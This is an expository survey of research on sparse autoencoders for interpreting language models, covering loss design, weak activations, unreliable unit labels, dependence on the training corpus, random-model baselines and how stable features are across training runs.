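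Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models with monosemantic neurons, but concluded that this could not fully work for language models. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

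A sparse autoencoder leaves the model as it is and learns a new description of its activations. Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one token. The autoencoder computes an activation for each of its units,

f_i = ReLU(u_i · (x − b) + c_i),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then tries to rebuild x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where d_i is a direction of length 1 that belongs to unit i. Training adjusts u, c, d and b to make the average of

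‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

as small as possible. The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few units at a time, and a larger λ means fewer.

An earlier example had two neurons and three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7). When C occurs alone, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from units for A and B at a penalty of 1.4λ, or from a unit for C at a penalty of about λ, so the loss correctly favours C. But when A and B occur together and the activations are (1, 1), the C unit still has the lower penalty, at 1.4λ against 2λ, so the loss wrongly favours C. The method relies on such coincidences being rare.

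### Checks on weak activations

The 2023 experiment used a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the autoencoder the team studied most closely had 4,096 units. The team knew that a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic in its top examples, so they checked the units at every level of activation.

One unit responds to Arabic script, which is rare in the training data but makes up 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. The share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and only 25% where the unit is barely active. The team argues that strong activations affect the output more, and that most of the unit's total activation comes from Arabic text. At least for this unit, this answers the objection that many weak activations can outweigh a few strong ones. Setting the unit to zero also made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

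The unit sometimes stays inactive on Arabic, for example on the prefix "al-" ("the"). In those places, another unit specific to Arabic script is active.

The team chose this unit partly because software can easily recognise Arabic script. To judge more typical units, one author scored 412 samples from 162 units and neurons without knowing whether each sample came from a unit or a neuron. Each sample came from one of 11 evenly spaced levels of activation. The median score was 12 for the autoencoder's units and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the author couldn't form a guess.

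That is a large difference, and it doesn't depend on top examples alone. But a unit is weakly active far more often than it is strongly active, so sampling at evenly spaced levels gives strong activations much more weight than a random sample would. The strong activations also fitted the units' descriptions better than the weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some units may point at a slight angle to the feature they should represent. Such a unit would respond most strongly to the right feature and weakly to others.

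### Names that don't activate the unit

Most descriptions of autoencoder units still come from top examples. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead sample from a unit's whole range of activations. Their units come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer. The researchers sort each unit's activations into 20 bins by strength and give each activation in a bin of n the weight 1/n^0.9. A bin with 10,000 activations supplies only about 1.6 times as many examples as a bin with 100, so the common weak activations don't crowd out the rare strong ones. They then group the examples by which earlier units and attention heads contributed to the activation, because they expect some units to still be polysemantic.

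*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes measuring how interpretable a unit is without using a description of it. One of its tests is intruder detection, in which a judge picks the example that doesn't belong from a set of several.

A label can be badly wrong even when the unit is fine. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a unit that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the unit at all. A narrower explanation, which mentioned the programming language Dart and objects such as "package:flutter", led to texts that activated it more strongly than any of Neuronpedia's examples. Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that this is a fault in the labelling. However, the case is one of two that the developers chose to demonstrate their method, so we can't tell from it how often labels fail like this.

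*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found incorrect labels when it looked up the units that best predicted the answers in various classification tasks. Some of those units had no obvious connection to the task. The best unit for telling whether a historical figure was male was labeled "references to female individuals", but that label makes sense, since a classifier can treat the unit being inactive as evidence that the figure was male.

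### New texts like the top examples

Tian and colleagues tested units without describing them, to separate faults in the units from faults in their descriptions. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a unit, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share that activated the unit, which they call the unit's sensitivity. This is a kind of recall, measured on texts similar to the top examples. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the unit, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

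Among autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 units and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. GPT-2 XL neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that GPT-4's best explanations covered, although that figure also reflects faults in the explanations. The autoencoder averages are probably too high, because the researchers had already excluded units that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

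Individual units can fail even when the average is high. In one autoencoder with a million units, 1,347 of the units tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts that resembled their top examples, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth.

The new texts don't seem to have failed because they were poor matches for the real examples. Annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a unit with the unit's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% indistinguishable in kind from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the unit.

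One known cause is absorption. If an autoencoder has a unit for mathematics and another for algebra, the training penalty on activity favors using only the algebra unit on algebra. The mathematics unit then responds to all mathematics except algebra. As with the Arabic prefix, the autoencoder still represents the feature, so someone who reads all the active units together loses little. But someone who searches for mathematical text with the mathematics unit alone will miss the algebra, and can't tell this from the unit's top examples.

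### What the autoencoder trained on

When Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the corpus, the top examples changed but the neuron stayed the same. An autoencoder learns its units from a corpus, so the choice of corpus also affects which units exist.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Both had 32,768 units. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens from chatbot conversations. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in the model's activations that each autoencoder reproduced.

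| Training text | Test text | Units active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

Each autoencoder used more units on the other's text and still performed worse. These differences were moderate, but there was a larger one for a direction that earlier work had linked to the model's refusal of harmful requests. The researchers calculated this direction as the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 units to approximate it better than a single unit from the chat autoencoder did.

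The units that contributed most also had quite different top examples in the two autoencoders. Two of the chat autoencoder's top three were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile autoencoder's top three was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Another Pile unit seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". A reader could correctly describe every unit in the Pile autoencoder without learning that the model has a direction for refusal.

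Kissane and colleagues think this is because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so an autoencoder gains little by using a unit for them. A simulation by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, supports this explanation. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Of four popular kinds of autoencoder, three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, yet the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance.

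The obvious remedy is to train the autoencoder on text that contains what one is looking for. Kissane, Nanda and colleagues were pleased that this worked, but they had hoped to train one autoencoder and use it for everything, which now seemed much less likely. In their experiments, the training text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained with chat text on the model before its chat training did better on the refusal direction than one trained with the Pile on the chat model. They studied a single small model and trained one autoencoder per corpus, so some of the differences between individual units could be due to chance.

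*FaithfulSAE* (2025) suggests training the autoencoder on text that the model itself generated. It argues that unfamiliar text can produce "fake features", units that misrepresent the model's activations. Training on the model's own text should suit the study of what the model usually represents, but it seems less suitable for finding out how the model reacts to requests it would rarely write itself.

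Even a unit that works well on one kind of text may not work on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for units in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer. On the dataset used to select them, the best units were about 0.8 accurate, compared with 0.9 for ordinary probes. Their performance on new domains was inconsistent. Several also did well on questions about equations, but only a few did on two other sets of questions. The probes failed on some of the same data, so the problem is not unique to autoencoders. At least one unit did well where the probes did poorly, but choosing units by their accuracy on the original dataset can easily miss it.

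### Autoencoders on random models

In the BERT study, random directions had patterns as often as neurons did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for autoencoders by randomising the language model underneath. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in these versions:

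- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread, either with or without the vectors that represent each token;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

For each version, the researchers trained autoencoders on several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text, and sampled 100 units from each autoencoder. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe each unit from its top examples. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether the unit was really active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

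In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. That fits the results of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores did separate their one-layer model from a copy with shuffled weights.

The units in the untrained models explain much of this. One is active on the word "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its top examples are a good guide to what activates it, so a high score is justified. But even an untrained model gives the same word a similar vector each time, and the autoencoder can detect that. The high score is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a concept.

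Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely a unit's activation was spread over different tokens. A unit active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had units that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The researchers stress that autoencoders may still find something extra in trained models, even though average interpretability scores fail to show it.

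Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the directions d_i at random. In another, they fixed the weights u_i at random, so each unit's trigger was a random direction and only its threshold could adapt. In a third, they let the directions d_i move but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, they report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines also scored close to the trained autoencoders in tests of whether units matched known concepts and whether changing those units changed the right facts.

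The third version is less random than it sounds, and its units could learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, while a purely random direction in this model's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with random triggers is the closer counterpart to BERT's random directions, and a high score there is more damaging.

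Other measures do separate learned units from random ones. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counted how many units in the image model DINOv2 almost perfectly captured a broad category. Of 491,520 autoencoder units, 479 did, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. The autoencoder's units also did better than the model's original representation on images unlike the training data. But only about one unit in a thousand met the category test, and the results come from images, so they give limited support for trusting units in language models.

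Chance also affects which units an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 units and were trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the units were shared between runs. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent between runs than TopK ones, even though TopK had recovered the most features in the simulation.

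Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of learned features. The units that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others matter much less individually, and together they cover regions of the activation space that do reappear, so different runs may just be dividing the same regions differently. Most of these unstable units respond to rare words or other surface details, so their top examples can easily be uniform. A researcher who selects units for their clean-looking examples may therefore end up with many that barely affect the model. Training a second autoencoder and checking which units reappear would help to identify these weak units.
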